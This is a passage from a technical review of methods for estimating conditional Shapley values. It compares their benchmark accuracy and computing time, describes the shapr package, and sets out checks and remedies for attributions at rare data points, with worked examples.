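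| Random forest, tuned | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Random forest, default settings | 1.312 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.028 |
| CatBoost | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

TabPFN had the best scores on both abalone datasets and the diabetes data, and tree-based regressions had the best scores on Adult and wine. TabPFN was only marginally worse on Adult, but on wine it scored 0.129 and the random forest scored 0.071. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse wherever it does not win, which understates the gap on wine. That gap implies that TabPFN's typical error in *v(S)* was at least 0.24, for predictions of a quality score between 0 and 10. The versions of TabPFN trained only on synthetic data scored 0.142 to 0.145 on wine, about the same as the marginal value.

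Many of the other differences are too small to rank the methods. Olsen and colleagues trained the same neural-network surrogate ten times on the continuous abalone data, changing only its random starting values. The scores averaged 1.178 with a standard deviation of 0.007, so a gap like the one between 1.169 and 1.182 could come from the starting values alone. On Adult, the scores of 0.026 and 0.027 come from only 162 test cases.

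The differences in computing time are much larger:

| Method | Abalone, continuous | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Projection pursuit | 2 minutes | 14.5 days |
| Autoencoder | 2.6 hours | 5.5 days |
| Random forest, tuned | 1.2 hours | 98.6 days |
| Random forest, default settings | 44 seconds | 13 hours |
| CatBoost | 6 minutes | 35.4 days |
| TabPFN, eight predictions | 2 minutes (GPU) | 3 days (GPU) |
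| TabPFN, one prediction | 35 seconds (GPU) | 11 hours (GPU) |

The TabPFN times are elapsed times on a graphics processor (GPU). The others are CPU times summed over all processor cores, so the two are not directly comparable. The Adult experiments also ran on a different computer from the other CPU experiments.

For the abalone data with sex included, Olsen and Christensen contrast TabPFN's four minutes with the autoencoder's twelve hours. But projection pursuit regression also took about four minutes, on an ordinary processor, and scored 1.185, close to the autoencoder's 1.180.

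Tuning a random forest for the Adult data took more than three months of processor time and improved the score by only 0.001. Tuning helped more on the abalone and diabetes data. In the simulations, untuned regressions were usually less accurate.

### Why the best method changes

Fitting a normal distribution takes few observations, but if the features are not normally distributed, more data will not remove the resulting error. Among the real datasets, it came close to the best score only on the diabetes data, where most features look roughly normal.

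By contrast, a regression of the same type as the model came first or tied for first on four of the five datasets in the 2024 study. This fits Olsen and colleagues' advice to match the regression to the model.

The advice to match the estimator to the model cannot be fully tested on the real datasets, because the researchers chose each model partly for its accuracy on that dataset. A random forest may estimate *v(S)* well for the wine data because the model being explained is also a random forest, or because forests suit the wine data. These explanations are easier to separate in the simulations, where the researchers changed the model but kept the feature distribution the same. Projection pursuit regression did well when the model was of the same type, and CatBoost overtook it by a tiny margin when the model was a random forest. Matching the model is a sensible way to pick a first candidate,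 but it does not replace comparing the estimators.

### Gaps in the benchmarks

The simulations had eight features and the real datasets had between seven and fourteen. The estimators' rankings may not hold for a model with 100 features, where an analyst has to sample coalitions and most coalitions have far more known features.

The benchmarks also seldom report results by density. Olsen and colleagues note that, on the Burr data, errors were often higher for extreme observations because the methods had few similar cases to learn from. They do not report how much higher the errors were, or whether the ranking of the methods changed for those observations.

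A better score also doesn't necessarily mean a more useful explanation. In the case reviews by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, standard measures of explanation quality did not reliably predict how clear or useful analysts found the explanations, though the study did not include MSE_v.

### A procedure for choosing

These steps assume that the analyst wants the conditional value:

1. **Check whether the features depend on each other.** If they are practically independent, use the marginal value. Plot the features as well as computing correlations, because a curved relationship can have a correlation of zero.
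2. **Count the features.** With up to about ten, evaluate every coalition. With more, sample coalitions or combine related features into groups. Putting 14 features into five groups reduces 16,384 coalitions to 32, but the result is one attribution per group.
3. **Shortlist two or three methods** that suit the data and the model, using the table below.
4. **Consider how many predictions need explaining.** Regressions take time to train but then explain predictions almost instantly. Sampling methods have to run the model many times for every new target point.
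5. **Score the shortlist with MSE_v** on cases that none of the methods has used. Start with default settings, and spend time on tuning only if it improves the score.

| Features | Model | Methods to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric, roughly normal | Any | Normal distribution, Gaussian copula |
| Numeric, not normal | Smooth | Projection pursuit regression, TabPFN, autoencoder |
| Numeric, not normal | Tree-based | Random forest, CatBoost |
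| Numeric and categorical | Smooth | Projection pursuit regression, TabPFN, autoencoder |
| Numeric and categorical | Tree-based | Random forest, CatBoost, autoencoder |
| All categorical, few combinations | Any | Exact matching |
| Too many for separate regressions | Any | Autoencoder or a single surrogate, with sampled coalitions |

Timings from one simulation illustrate step 4. The normal distribution method needed no real training but took 8.9 seconds of processor time per prediction. Projection pursuit regression trained in 99 seconds and then explained all 250 predictions in less than a second, so it was faster overall from the twelfth prediction. A tuned random forest took 59 minutes to train, so it needed about 400 predictions to match the normal distribution method's total time. Regression had the advantage here because the model was slow to run. With a faster model, sampling stays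 competitive for more predictions.

In step 5, the analyst should subtract one method's squared errors from the other's case by case, then compute the average difference and its standard error. This removes much of the noise that the two scores share. If the predictions that matter are unusual, the comparison is worth repeating on the test cases furthest from the rest of the data. Only comparisons between methods on the same cases are meaningful, because the variance that no method can remove may differ between ordinary and unusual cases.

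### The shapr package

The R package shapr contains most of the methods in this comparison. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, in *Package 'shapr'*, the manual for version 1.1.0 from October 2026, list eleven approaches:

| Name in shapr | Method |
|---|---|
| `independence` | Marginal value |
| `empirical` | Kernel averaging |
| `gaussian` | Normal distribution |
| `copula` | Gaussian copula |
| `ctree` | Conditional inference trees |
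| `vaeac` | Autoencoder |
| `arf` | Adversarial random forests, which learn the distribution of the features with trees |
| `categorical` | Frequencies of matching cases, for categorical features only |
| `timeseries` | Kernel averaging for time series |
| `regression_separate` | One regression for each coalition |
| `regression_surrogate` | One regression for all coalitions |

The package has no dedicated approach for vine copulas or TabPFN. Its two regression approaches accept any regression model from tidymodels, a popular collection of R packages. An analyst can use different sampling approaches for different coalition sizes, as Aas and colleagues did, but cannot combine the regression approaches with others. Python users can call the package through a wrapper, which still requires R.

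The analyst has to choose an approach, but each one has default settings, some of which are poor choices for a serious comparison. Both regression approaches use linear regression by default. Kernel averaging uses a fixed bandwidth of 0.1. The autoencoder trains for 100 passes through the data, but in the supplement by Olsen and colleagues, its score on the continuous abalone data improved from 1.340 after 200 passes to 1.182 after 10,000.

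With more than five features, shapr by default samples coalitions in rounds until the attributions are stable. According to the introduction by Jullum and colleagues, that means every attribution's standard deviation is below 2% of the range of the attributions. This standard deviation measures only the noise from sampling coalitions, not errors in *v(S)*.

The package reports MSE_v with every explanation and can plot it for several approaches side by side. Jullum and colleagues recommend comparing plausible approaches this way when computing time allows. Their introductory example explains six predictions of ozone levels and has an MSE_v of 208 with a standard deviation of 116, so six cases are far too few to choose between methods.

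## Checking an attribution at a rare point

Even the estimator with the best MSE_v can be badly wrong at the unusual case that someone needs explained. When the correct attribution cannot be known, an analyst has to look for signs of particular failures. Each of the six checks below catches some errors and misses others. They all keep the model fixed and test only the estimates of *v(S)*.

### Counting the supporting observations

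An attribution at a rare point can be checked by counting, for each coalition, the observations close to the target on every known feature, or by computing the effective sample size if the estimator uses weights. The distance from the average of these observations to the target is also worth recording, because the neighbours of an extreme point are mostly on one side. If there are too many coalitions to check, a random sample of the coalitions of each size is enough.

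The number of observations a coalition needs depends on how much the model's predictions for them vary. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 50, estimating *v(S)* to an accuracy of about 10 takes about 25 observations.

Coalitions with many known features are the first to have too few matches, and they also get most of the weight. Suppose there are ten features and only coalitions of up to two have enough matches. The Shapley formula gives each coalition size a tenth of the weight in every attribution, so 80% of the weight falls on differences that involve at least one average over too few matches.

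An estimate can be accurate even when the point has few close neighbours. For example, a normal distribution fitted to normally distributed data can give good estimates without any. A high count of close neighbours can also mislead if the definition of "close" is too loose.

For tree models, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the counts in the leaves to compute ranges for the attributions. The method adds a few hypothetical cases of unknown class to the leaves and computes the lowest and highest attributions that could result. Two extra cases could put the proportion of positives between 0.32 and 0.35 in a leaf with 20 positives out of 60 (0.33), but between 0.29 and 0.57 in a leaf with 2 out of 5 (0.40).

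For one patient in a diabetes dataset, the attribution ranges for glucose (0.133 to 0.141) and body mass index (0.122 to 0.135) overlapped, but both were well above the range for age (0.053 to 0.073). An analyst could therefore report that glucose and body mass index were the top two features, but not which ranked first.

Zhu and colleagues retrained the model on resampled data and found that the ranges tended to be wider for features whose attributions varied more. The rank correlation between range width and this variation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests and 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. However, the method treats the probability of reaching each leaf, given the known features, as exact. Errors in the conditional value come from those probabilities, so the method tests whether the model's predictions are based on enough data, not whether the estimates of *v(S)* are.

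### Refitting on resampled data

The bootstrap estimates how much an attribution depends on the particular observations collected:

1. Draw rows from the background data at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Refit the estimator to them, including any tuning.
3. Recompute the attribution at the target.
4. Repeat at least 100 times and look at the spread.

Each row is absent from about 37% of the bootstrap resamples. If an attribution depends on a single row, such as a lone neighbour or the target's own row, its values across resamples therefore tend to split into two clusters.

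Rerunning the estimator with a new random seed leaves out the variation that comes from having limited data, which resampling the training rows would include. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran conditional inference trees five times for each of 79 patients, using the same 313 training rows every time. The top feature changed between runs for 10% of patients with one model and 13% with another.

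The standard deviations that shapr reports also leave out this variation. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) found them slightly too large even as a measure of coalition noise.

To test the effect of sample size, Zhao and colleagues computed attributions for 100 predictions using random background samples of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases from the bike-rental and census data. They then measured the average difference between these attributions and those the same method gave with the full training set (15,379 bike records or 32,561 census records).

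The difference generally shrank as the samples grew. The surrogate, a single regression for all coalitions, needed the most data. On the census data, its difference at 10,000 cases was still much larger than those of the marginal, product and uniform rules.

The audit compared each method with its own result on the full data, so it measures stability, not accuracy. The fixed baseline scored a perfect zero at every sample size because it does not use the background data. Results from the largest samples may also look more stable than they are. If those samples came from the training set, 10,000 bike records make up 65% of the reference data, and for a simple average this overlap would hide about 40% of the random error.

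Hwang and colleagues found that marginal attributions can also be stable but inaccurate. Replacing the background data with 100 cluster centres made the results nearly identical from run to run. But for a decision tree trained on credit data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples of 100 rows.

Resampling also cannot reveal an error that every resample shares, such as one caused by a false assumption about the distribution or by a type of case missing from the data.

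### Varying the bandwidth or complexity

The analyst should at least try halving and doubling any setting that controls how much an estimator smooths the data. For kernel averaging this is the bandwidth, and for a regression it might be the tree depth or penalty size.

Take the earlier model *f* = *x₁* + *x₂*, with standard normal features, a correlation of 0.8 and a target at *x₁* = 3. The correct *v*({1}) is 5.4. With 1,000 observations, kernel averaging gives the following results on average:

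| Bandwidth | Estimate of *v*({1}) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 | 193 |
| 0.5 | 4.92 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 5.26 | 6 |

A steady drift like this one is a sign of bias and suggests that the correct value lies further in the same direction. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the random error is already about 0.27, larger than the remaining bias of 0.14, so a narrower bandwidth would not help much. If the estimates jump around instead of drifting, there are too few neighbours.

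Held-out error is a poor guide to the right setting for a rare target, because it mostly reflects ordinary cases.

This check misses errors that persist at every setting. For example, a linear regression fits a straight line whatever its penalty, even where the true relationship curves.

### Comparing different kinds of estimator

Comparing estimators is most informative when they fill gaps in the data differently, as a kernel average, a fitted distribution and a regression do. The normal distribution and the Gaussian copula are too similar for this, since both can miss a dependence with zero correlation. The estimators must also target the same quantity, so a marginal attribution does not belong in the comparison.

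If two estimators disagree, at least one is wrong. The observations nearest the target can help show which. If a fitted distribution's predictions for them are consistently too high or too low, its estimate at the target is probably off in the same direction.

Agreement among the estimators is weaker evidence because they all use the same observations. For example, if the model's output jumps only in a region with no observations, kernel averaging and regression both miss the jump.

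### Adding a noise feature

A feature that the model ignores and that is independent of all the other features should get an attribution of zero. An analyst can add such a feature to have a known answer to check the estimates against.

The independence is essential because a feature that the true model does not use can get credit through its correlation with one that the model does use. In an experiment in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), such a feature got the largest attribution at more than 30% of points. The calculation used the exact conditional distributions, so this was not an estimation error.

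The noise feature should also have a rare value at the target, as in the second audit by Zhao and colleagues. They added a noise feature to both datasets, drawing its values from a standard normal distribution 99.9% of the time and from a normal distribution centred on 10 otherwise. They trained a surrogate on the full training set and explained 100 predictions where the noise feature had an ordinary value and 100 where it had a rare one. The surrogate gave the noise feature high importance when its value was rare.

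The training sets would have contained only about 15 and 33 rare values, so most of the 100 cases with rare values were probably not in the surrogate's training data. This suggests that a surrogate can make this mistake even when it has not memorised the target itself.

A simple way to create a suitable noise feature is to copy the column in which the target's value is most unusual, keep that value in place, and shuffle the others among the remaining rows. The target's value is as rare in the copy as in the original, but the copy is unrelated to anything else. Repeating the shuffle shows how large an attribution can be by chance. The test is somewhat harsh, because coalitions that contain both the copy and the original have even fewer matches than they would without the copy.

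This check only catches estimators that see dependence where there is none. The marginal value, for instance, passes every time.

### Adding a copy of a feature

An analyst can test whether an estimator ignores real dependence by adding an exact copy of a feature. Knowing either version reveals the other, so their conditional attributions must be equal, and an estimator that ignores the dependence should fail to make them equal.

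In their third audit, Zhao and colleagues used pairs of nearly or exactly equivalent features. The bike data included the temperature and the "feels like" temperature (correlation 0.99), and the census data included weekly working time in both hours and minutes. For 100 predictions from each dataset, they compared the average absolute attributions of the two features in each pair.

TreeSHAP and the four rules for hybrid samples all gave the temperature much more credit than the "feels like" temperature, and gave minutes no credit. Only the surrogate shared the credit, giving similar amounts to the two temperatures but different amounts to hours and minutes, which should have received equal credit. These are averages, so they do not show how evenly the surrogate split the credit in any one prediction.

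Adding a copy also changes the correct attributions of the other features, so the analyst should only compare the two copies with each other.

Exact matching passes this check when it splits the credit equally among all the features. The noise check would catch that error, because the noise feature would get an equal share too. But an estimator can pass both checks and still be wrong. In the earlier example where *x₂* depended on the square of *x₁*, an estimator that fits a normal distribution would give a noise feature almost no credit and split the credit equally between copies of *x₂*. Yet its attributions before adding those features are 0 and 8 instead of 4 and 4.

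### Confidence intervals for average importance

A confidence interval with a proven error rate would be more rigorous than these checks. Gnasso derived such intervals in 2026 for conditional Shapley values, but they apply to a feature's average importance across the population. The value function is

$$V(S)=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v(S))^2\bigr]$$

so a feature is important if knowing it makes the best guess of the model's output more accurate.

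Gnasso estimates *v(S)* by averaging predictions over random draws from a fitted copula. Random error in that average inflates the squared difference between *f(x)* and *v(S)*. Suppose *f(x)* is 10, the correct *v(S)* is 7 and the predictions vary with a standard deviation of 4. The correct squared difference is 9, but with 20 draws the estimate averages 9 + 16/20 = 9.8.

To remove this bias, Gnasso splits the draws into two batches, averages each one separately, and multiplies the two differences:

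$$\bigl(f(x)-\hat v^{(a)}(S)\bigr)\bigl(f(x)-\hat v^{(b)}(S)\bigr)$$

The random errors of the two batches are independent, so they cancel on average and the expected result is 9. Gnasso averages these products over all observations, and for each observation uses a copula fitted to the other parts of the data. The standard error comes from how much the results vary between observations.

With 500 observations of five independent normal features and a linear model, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of 100 simulated datasets, depending on the feature. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. In a separate run, increasing the number of observations from 500 to 2,000 lowered coverage for the first of these features from 76% to 46%, because the reported standard error shrank much faster than the actual error.

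The copula can also have the wrong shape. Gnasso fitted a Gaussian copula to two features that were most strongly dependent at low values, and coverage fell to 80% and 88%. A bound limits how much a wrong copula can change the importance:

$$\text{error}\le 2C_0\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},\qquad C_0=2M(2M+L)$$

Here *M* is the largest absolute prediction, and *L* limits how much *v(S)* can change when the conditional distribution changes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the true copula is from the closest one in the fitted family.

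The bound is too loose to be much use in practice. If predictions lie between −1 and 1, *L* can be 2 and the bound is 16√(2KL). No feature's importance can exceed 1 in this case, so the bound is informative only if the KL divergence is below about 0.002. Ignoring a correlation of just 0.06 between two normal features produces a divergence of that size. The analyst also cannot calculate the divergence without knowing the true copula.

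Even a perfect interval for a feature's average importance cannot show whether its attribution at a rare point is correct. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of a rare type, and errors in *v(S)* change the feature's contribution to the average by 50 in each such case. Its average importance changes by 0.05. In Gnasso's simulation, the interval for a feature with an importance of 1 extended about 0.24 in each direction, about five times that change. A sample of 500 would also have a 61% chance of containing no cases of the rare type.

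The theory also assumes that the density of the data stays above a fixed positive level wherever cases can occur, which excludes regions where observations become arbitrarily rare. Normally distributed features, including those in Gnasso's simulations, violate this assumption. Gnasso notes that an interval for a single point would have to rely on observations near that point. The share of the data that is near enough shrinks roughly as *h*^|*S*|, where *h* is the bandwidth and |*S*| is the number of known features, so with a bandwidth of 0.2 and three known features it is on the order of 0.008.

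Other recent intervals have the same gap. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) covers only the marginal value and leaves the conditional value to future work. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), earlier intervals for the attributions of individual features guarantee coverage only on average across cases. Such a 95% guarantee could hold even if the interval were wrong for every case of a type that makes up one in 1,000.

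### A worked audit

In this made-up example, a model predicts a van's yearly repair cost in euros as 1,000 + 200 × mileage + 300 × age. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the fleet average and have a correlation of 0.8. The target van has a mileage of 3 and an age of 1, so its predicted cost is 1,900, which is 900 above average. The fleet manager wants to know whether mileage is the main reason.

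The background data cover 1,000 other vans. To estimate *v(S)*, the analyst averages over all vans within 0.25 standard deviations of the target on the known features, or over the six nearest if fewer than six are that close. The known features keep the target's values, and the unknown ones take their values from these vans.

**Support.** For age, 121 vans are close enough. Their average mileage is 0.8, so *v*({age}) is 1,000 + 160 + 300 = 1,460. For mileage, only three vans are close enough, so the analyst uses the six nearest:

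| Mileage | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Their average age is 1.6, so *v*({mileage}) is 1,000 + 600 + 480 = 2,080. The attributions are 760 for mileage and 140 for age.

**Resampling.** The standard error of each attribution is about 30, nearly all of it from the six vans.

**Number of neighbours and type of estimator.** The analyst tries the three nearest vans and the 23 nearest, then a regression tree and a fitted normal distribution:

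| Estimator | *v*({mileage}) | Mileage | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearest vans | 2,020 | 730 | 170 |
| Six nearest vans | 2,080 | 760 | 140 |
| 23 nearest vans | 2,110 | 775 | 125 |
| Regression tree | 2,060 | 750 | 150 |
| Normal distribution | 2,320 | 880 | 20 |

The normal distribution is the exception. Its attributions have a standard error of only about 9, so resampling doesn't reveal a problem. But it predicts an average age of 2.33 for the six vans, whose actual average is 1.6. The gap is about three standard errors, so average age probably rises more slowly at high mileages and 880 is probably too high, though six vans are too few to be sure.

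To measure how much attribution noise alone can produce, the analyst shuffles a copy of the mileage column, keeping the target's value of 3. Over many shuffles, the shuffled copy gets an average absolute attribution of about 50, mostly because its *v* is estimated from six more or less random vans. Age's attribution of 140 is less than three times as large.

When an exact copy of mileage is added, the original gets an attribution of 463 and the copy gets 414. They should be equal, but when only the copy is known, the vans' own mileages replace the target's, and these are lower on average. The gap is small compared with either attribution. Age falls to 23, mostly because it now comes before both versions of mileage in only a third of the orders.

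The analyst should report the attribution as it stands if the checks barely change it, qualify it if the main claim holds but the numbers vary, and withhold it if the claim itself changes. Hwang and colleagues give an example that calls for withholding. A model predicted a 0.94 probability that a loan applicant was a bad risk, but no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of five runs.

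Mileage is the main reason for the van's extra €900 in every estimate, but the amounts vary, so the analyst should give the manager a range and say that high mileage accounts for roughly €700 to €900 of it. The analyst should not give a separate figure for age, because the estimates range from €20 to €170 and noise alone gets an attribution of about €50.

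## What to do when the data are too few

The best remedy for a failed check is to collect more cases like the target, but these may not exist. The fleet in the worked audit had only three vans close to the target's mileage. If the analyst can't collect more cases, they can ask a coarser question, use a value function that gives sparse regions less influence, or withhold the attribution.

### Coarser values

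Instead of explaining the effect of a mileage of exactly 3 standard deviations above average, the analyst can explain the effect of a mileage in the top tenth. This means cutting each feature into bins that hold equal numbers of observations and counting two cases as a match if they fall in the same bin. With 10,000 observations of independent features, the target has about this many matches:

| Known features | Ten bins per feature | Three bins per feature |
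|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,333 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 10 | 370 |
| 4 | 1 | 123 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 14 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 1.5 |

Bins with equal numbers of observations help most at the extremes. For a target at 3, only nine observations fell within a window of 0.1 standard deviations on one feature, but the bin for the top tenth holds 1,000. Binning does not remove the shortage when there are many features. Ten features with ten bins each have ten billion combinations, and Amoukou and colleagues warn that estimates for rarely filled combinations remain noisy.

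Using the top tenth makes the result less specific to the target van. The top tenth of a normally distributed feature averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the result mostly describes vans with far lower mileages than the target's. It is a fair answer to the question about the top tenth, but presenting it as the effect of a mileage of 3 would bring back the bias of a wide window.

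Binning also affects the total of the attributions, because if the model uses exact values, the average prediction over the matching cases usually differs from *f(x)* even when every feature is known. Amoukou and colleagues avoid this by training the model on the binned features, which they found often reduces the accuracy of tree-based models only slightly. But if the decision came from a model that used exact values, the analyst is then explaining a different model.

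### Groups of features

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of features instead of single ones, so all the features in a group become known together. The shapr package computes these attributions if given a named list of groups, as Jullum and colleagues explain in their introduction to it.

Grouping features reduces the number of averages to estimate, but does not by itself add matches to any of them. It can even remove the coalitions with the most matches, because the smallest coalition now contains a whole group. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, for example, explained predictions of car insurance claims with three groups: personal information, track record and details of the car. This leaves only six coalitions to estimate, but any coalition that includes personal information requires matching customers on at least 13 features, and few would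 match on all of them.

To gain matches, the analyst also has to coarsen the group. Suppose there are 10,000 flats, and floor area, number of rooms and number of windows form a group called "size". If the three features were independent, matching on the decile of each would leave about 10 flats. Matching on the decile of a single size score leaves 1,000. The score ignores differences within the group, such as that between a large flat with few rooms and a smaller one with many, so it works best when the features are strongly correlated. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas suggest grouping features either by meaning or by clustering those that depend on each other. Clustering suits this purpose better.

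### Why a group differs from the sum of its members

Suppose a prediction is 90 above the mean and three features carry the same information, so knowing any one of them reveals the whole difference. Whichever feature is added first gets the 90, so each averages 30 across all orderings. If two of the features are grouped and treated as one player, the group and the third feature each come first half the time, so each gets 45. The group gets less than the 60 its members received separately, and the third feature's attribution rises from 30 to 45, even though the model and the data are the same.

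Interactions can make a group's attribution differ from the sum of its features' attributions, even when the features are independent. Take three independent yes-or-no features that are each "yes" half the time, and a model that predicts 8 if all three are "yes" and 0 otherwise. For a target with three "yes" answers, each feature gets 2.33, so two of them add up to 4.67. Treated as a single feature, the same two get 4.50.

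Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas proved that a group's attribution equals the sum of its features' attributions if the groups are independent of each other and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. In their simulations with linear models, the gap between the two grew with the correlation between features. They also report a large gap for a non-linear model with independent features. That model combined features from different groups only in pairs. When features are independent, a pair's credit divides the same way whether or not the features are grouped, so the reported gap is probably an artefact of the simulation.

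A group's attribution and the sum of its members' attributions are both valid, but analysts should not compute one and report it as the other. For a category stored as several columns, however, only the group's attribution is right. In a simulation by Amoukou and colleagues, summing the columns' attributions often gave the wrong sign.

*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to Shapley values and related measures, recommends treating features as one player only when they form a real unit. Its example is fraud detection, where a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN all describe a suspicious login. Treating them as one player shows how much the login matters but not which signal matters most. The Owen value keeps that detail by dividing credit among groups first and then within each group. In the example with three equivalent features, it gives 22.5 to each member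 of the group and 45 to the third feature. However, dividing credit within a group requires coalitions in which only some of the group's features are known, so there are more averages to estimate.

### Weighting predictions by density

Changing a model where data are scarce can alter both its conditional and its baseline attributions, even if its predictions for ordinary cases stay almost the same. Yeh and colleagues therefore propose a value function that gives such regions little influence. Their joint baseline value is

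$$v(S)=f(h_S)\,p(h_S)$$

where *h_S* is the hybrid sample that takes the features outside *S* from a fixed baseline, and *p* is the density of the data at that point. A hybrid sample in a nearly empty region adds almost nothing, whatever the model predicts there.

Yeh and colleagues call a value function robust if there is a constant *T* such that, for any two models *f₁* and *f₂*,

$$\max_z |f_1(z)-f_2(z)|\,p(z)\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad|v_1(S)-v_2(S)|\le T\varepsilon$$

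for every coalition *S*. With ε = 0.01, the models may differ by 0.1 where the density is 0.1, and by 100 where it is 0.0001. An ordinary baseline value at the second point could change by 100, and no fixed *T* covers ever lower densities. The conditional value also fails, because it divides by the density of the known values, which can be just as low. The joint baseline value changes by at most ε, so it meets the condition with *T* = 1.

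They then prove that no other value function satisfies all of these conditions:

- It is linear in the model and in the density.
- It treats two features alike if the model, the density, the target and the baseline all do.
- It ignores a feature that affects neither the model nor the density.
- With no features known, it depends only on the prediction and the density at the baseline.
- Its total change, from no features known to all of them, is *f·p* at the target minus *f·p* at the baseline.
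- It depends only on inputs that share the target's values on *S*.
- It is robust in the sense above.

The condition on the total already contains the product *f·p*, so the theorem will not persuade anyone who wants the attributions to add up to a difference in predictions. Yeh and colleagues say the proof does not need this condition, but without it, twice the product would also satisfy the other conditions.

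One can estimate *p* by training a classifier to distinguish real observations from artificial ones in which the baseline's values replace a random set of features. If the classifier gives an input a probability *q* of being real, the input's density is proportional to *q*/(1 − *q*), so an input with a *q* of 0.9 has nine times the density of one with a *q* of 0.5. Training this classifier on photographs took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate that predicts the conditional value.

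### What the joint baseline value explains

In this made-up example, a model takes two yes-or-no features but uses only *x₁* to predict temperature. Both features are "yes" for the target and "no" for the baseline.

| Input | Prediction (°C) | Density | *f·p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Target's *x₁*, baseline's *x₂* | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Baseline's *x₁*, target's *x₂* | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
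| Target | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

The ordinary baseline attributions are 10 for *x₁* and 0 for *x₂*. The joint baseline attributions are:

- *x₁*: ½(2 − 5) + ½(2 − 3) = −2
- *x₂*: ½(3 − 5) + ½(2 − 2) = −1

The attributions add up to −3, the difference in *f·p*, although the prediction rises by 10 degrees. The feature responsible for the whole rise gets a negative attribution because its value at the target is rarer than its value at the baseline.

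Converting the predictions to kelvin adds about 273 to each. The ordinary attributions stay at 10 and 0, but the joint baseline attributions become −83.9 and −28.3. Adding a constant to the model adds that constant times the density to *f·p*, so the larger the constant, the more the attributions reflect the density instead of the model.

The method also has trouble at rare points, where it is supposed to help. Yeh and colleagues' target (3, −3, 10) is one example, and the model ignores *x₃* there. Using the true density, scaled to 1 at a baseline of zero, the attributions are about 0.06 for each of the first two features and −0.11 for *x₃*. The prediction is 60, but the attributions add up to almost zero because the density at the target is almost zero. In their comparison, Yeh and colleagues divided *x₃*'s attribution by the average of the other two and counted any result at or below zero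 as ideal, so a ratio of −2 passed.

The density is also an estimate, and its relative error is largest where observations are few. With four observations in a region, the relative standard error of its density is about 50%, compared with 5% for 400 observations. This may not matter much for an ordinary target, since a hybrid sample with a tiny density contributes little anyway, but for a target in a sparse region the error affects the target's own value.

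### Leaving out hybrid samples beyond the data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, use the density only to decide which hybrid samples to keep. Their method, ManifoldShap, computes the marginal value but discards every hybrid sample outside a chosen region *Z*:

$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\}\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr)}$$

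The result is an average prediction, so adding a constant to the model leaves the attributions unchanged. The attributions add up to *f(x)* minus the average prediction over cases in the region. Changes to the model outside *Z* have no effect.

The analyst has to set the boundary. One way is to include every point whose density exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the region contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9%. Another is to train a classifier to recognise real observations. Density estimates become unreliable with many features. The mean squared error of a standard kernel estimate shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−4/(4+*d*)), so with 20 features, halving the error takes 64 times as many observations. Taufiq and colleagues suggest using an autoencoder in such cases.

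One experiment used 500 points, two features with a correlation of 0.85, and a model that depended only on *x₁*. *x₂* ranked first for 4% of points under the restricted value, about 20% under a version of the joint baseline value averaged over many baselines, and none under the marginal value. When the model also depended on *x₂* outside the region, *x₂* ranked first for about 10% of points under the restricted value and more than half under the marginal value.

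They also used records of defendants and of crime in US communities to test models that relied only on race where data were plentiful. The restricted value ranked race first for most cases. The marginal, conditional and averaged joint baseline values more often favoured added columns that correlated with race.

These tests treat the marginal attributions of the original model as correct, which favours a method derived from the marginal value. They still show that the restricted value is less sensitive to errors in the density estimate. With 50 features, it ranked the intended feature first for 78% to 81% of points, whether the density estimate was poor or exact. The averaged joint baseline value did so for only 13%, even with the exact density.

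### Targets near the boundary

ManifoldShap requires the target to lie inside the region. If the region contains 99.9% of the data, the method cannot explain the most unusual 0.1% of cases, which may be the ones that need explaining.

Few hybrid samples remain for a case just inside the boundary. For example, two standard normal features might have a correlation of 0.8, with a region that contains 99.9% of cases. When only *x₁* is known, the analyst creates hybrid samples by combining it with values of *x₂* from 1,000 observations.

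| Target's *x₁* | Hybrid samples kept | Average *x₂*, restricted | Average *x₂*, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 910 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 139 | 1.59 | 2.40 |
| 3.5 | 20 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.7 | 2 | 2.92 | 2.96 |

The marginal average of *x₂* would be 0 in every row. The restricted value is therefore close to the marginal value for an ordinary target, but close to the conditional value for a target near the boundary. The same method can thus estimate different quantities for different targets, depending on how unusual each one is. The original shortage of data also returns, since an average over two hybrid samples is no more reliable than one over two neighbours.

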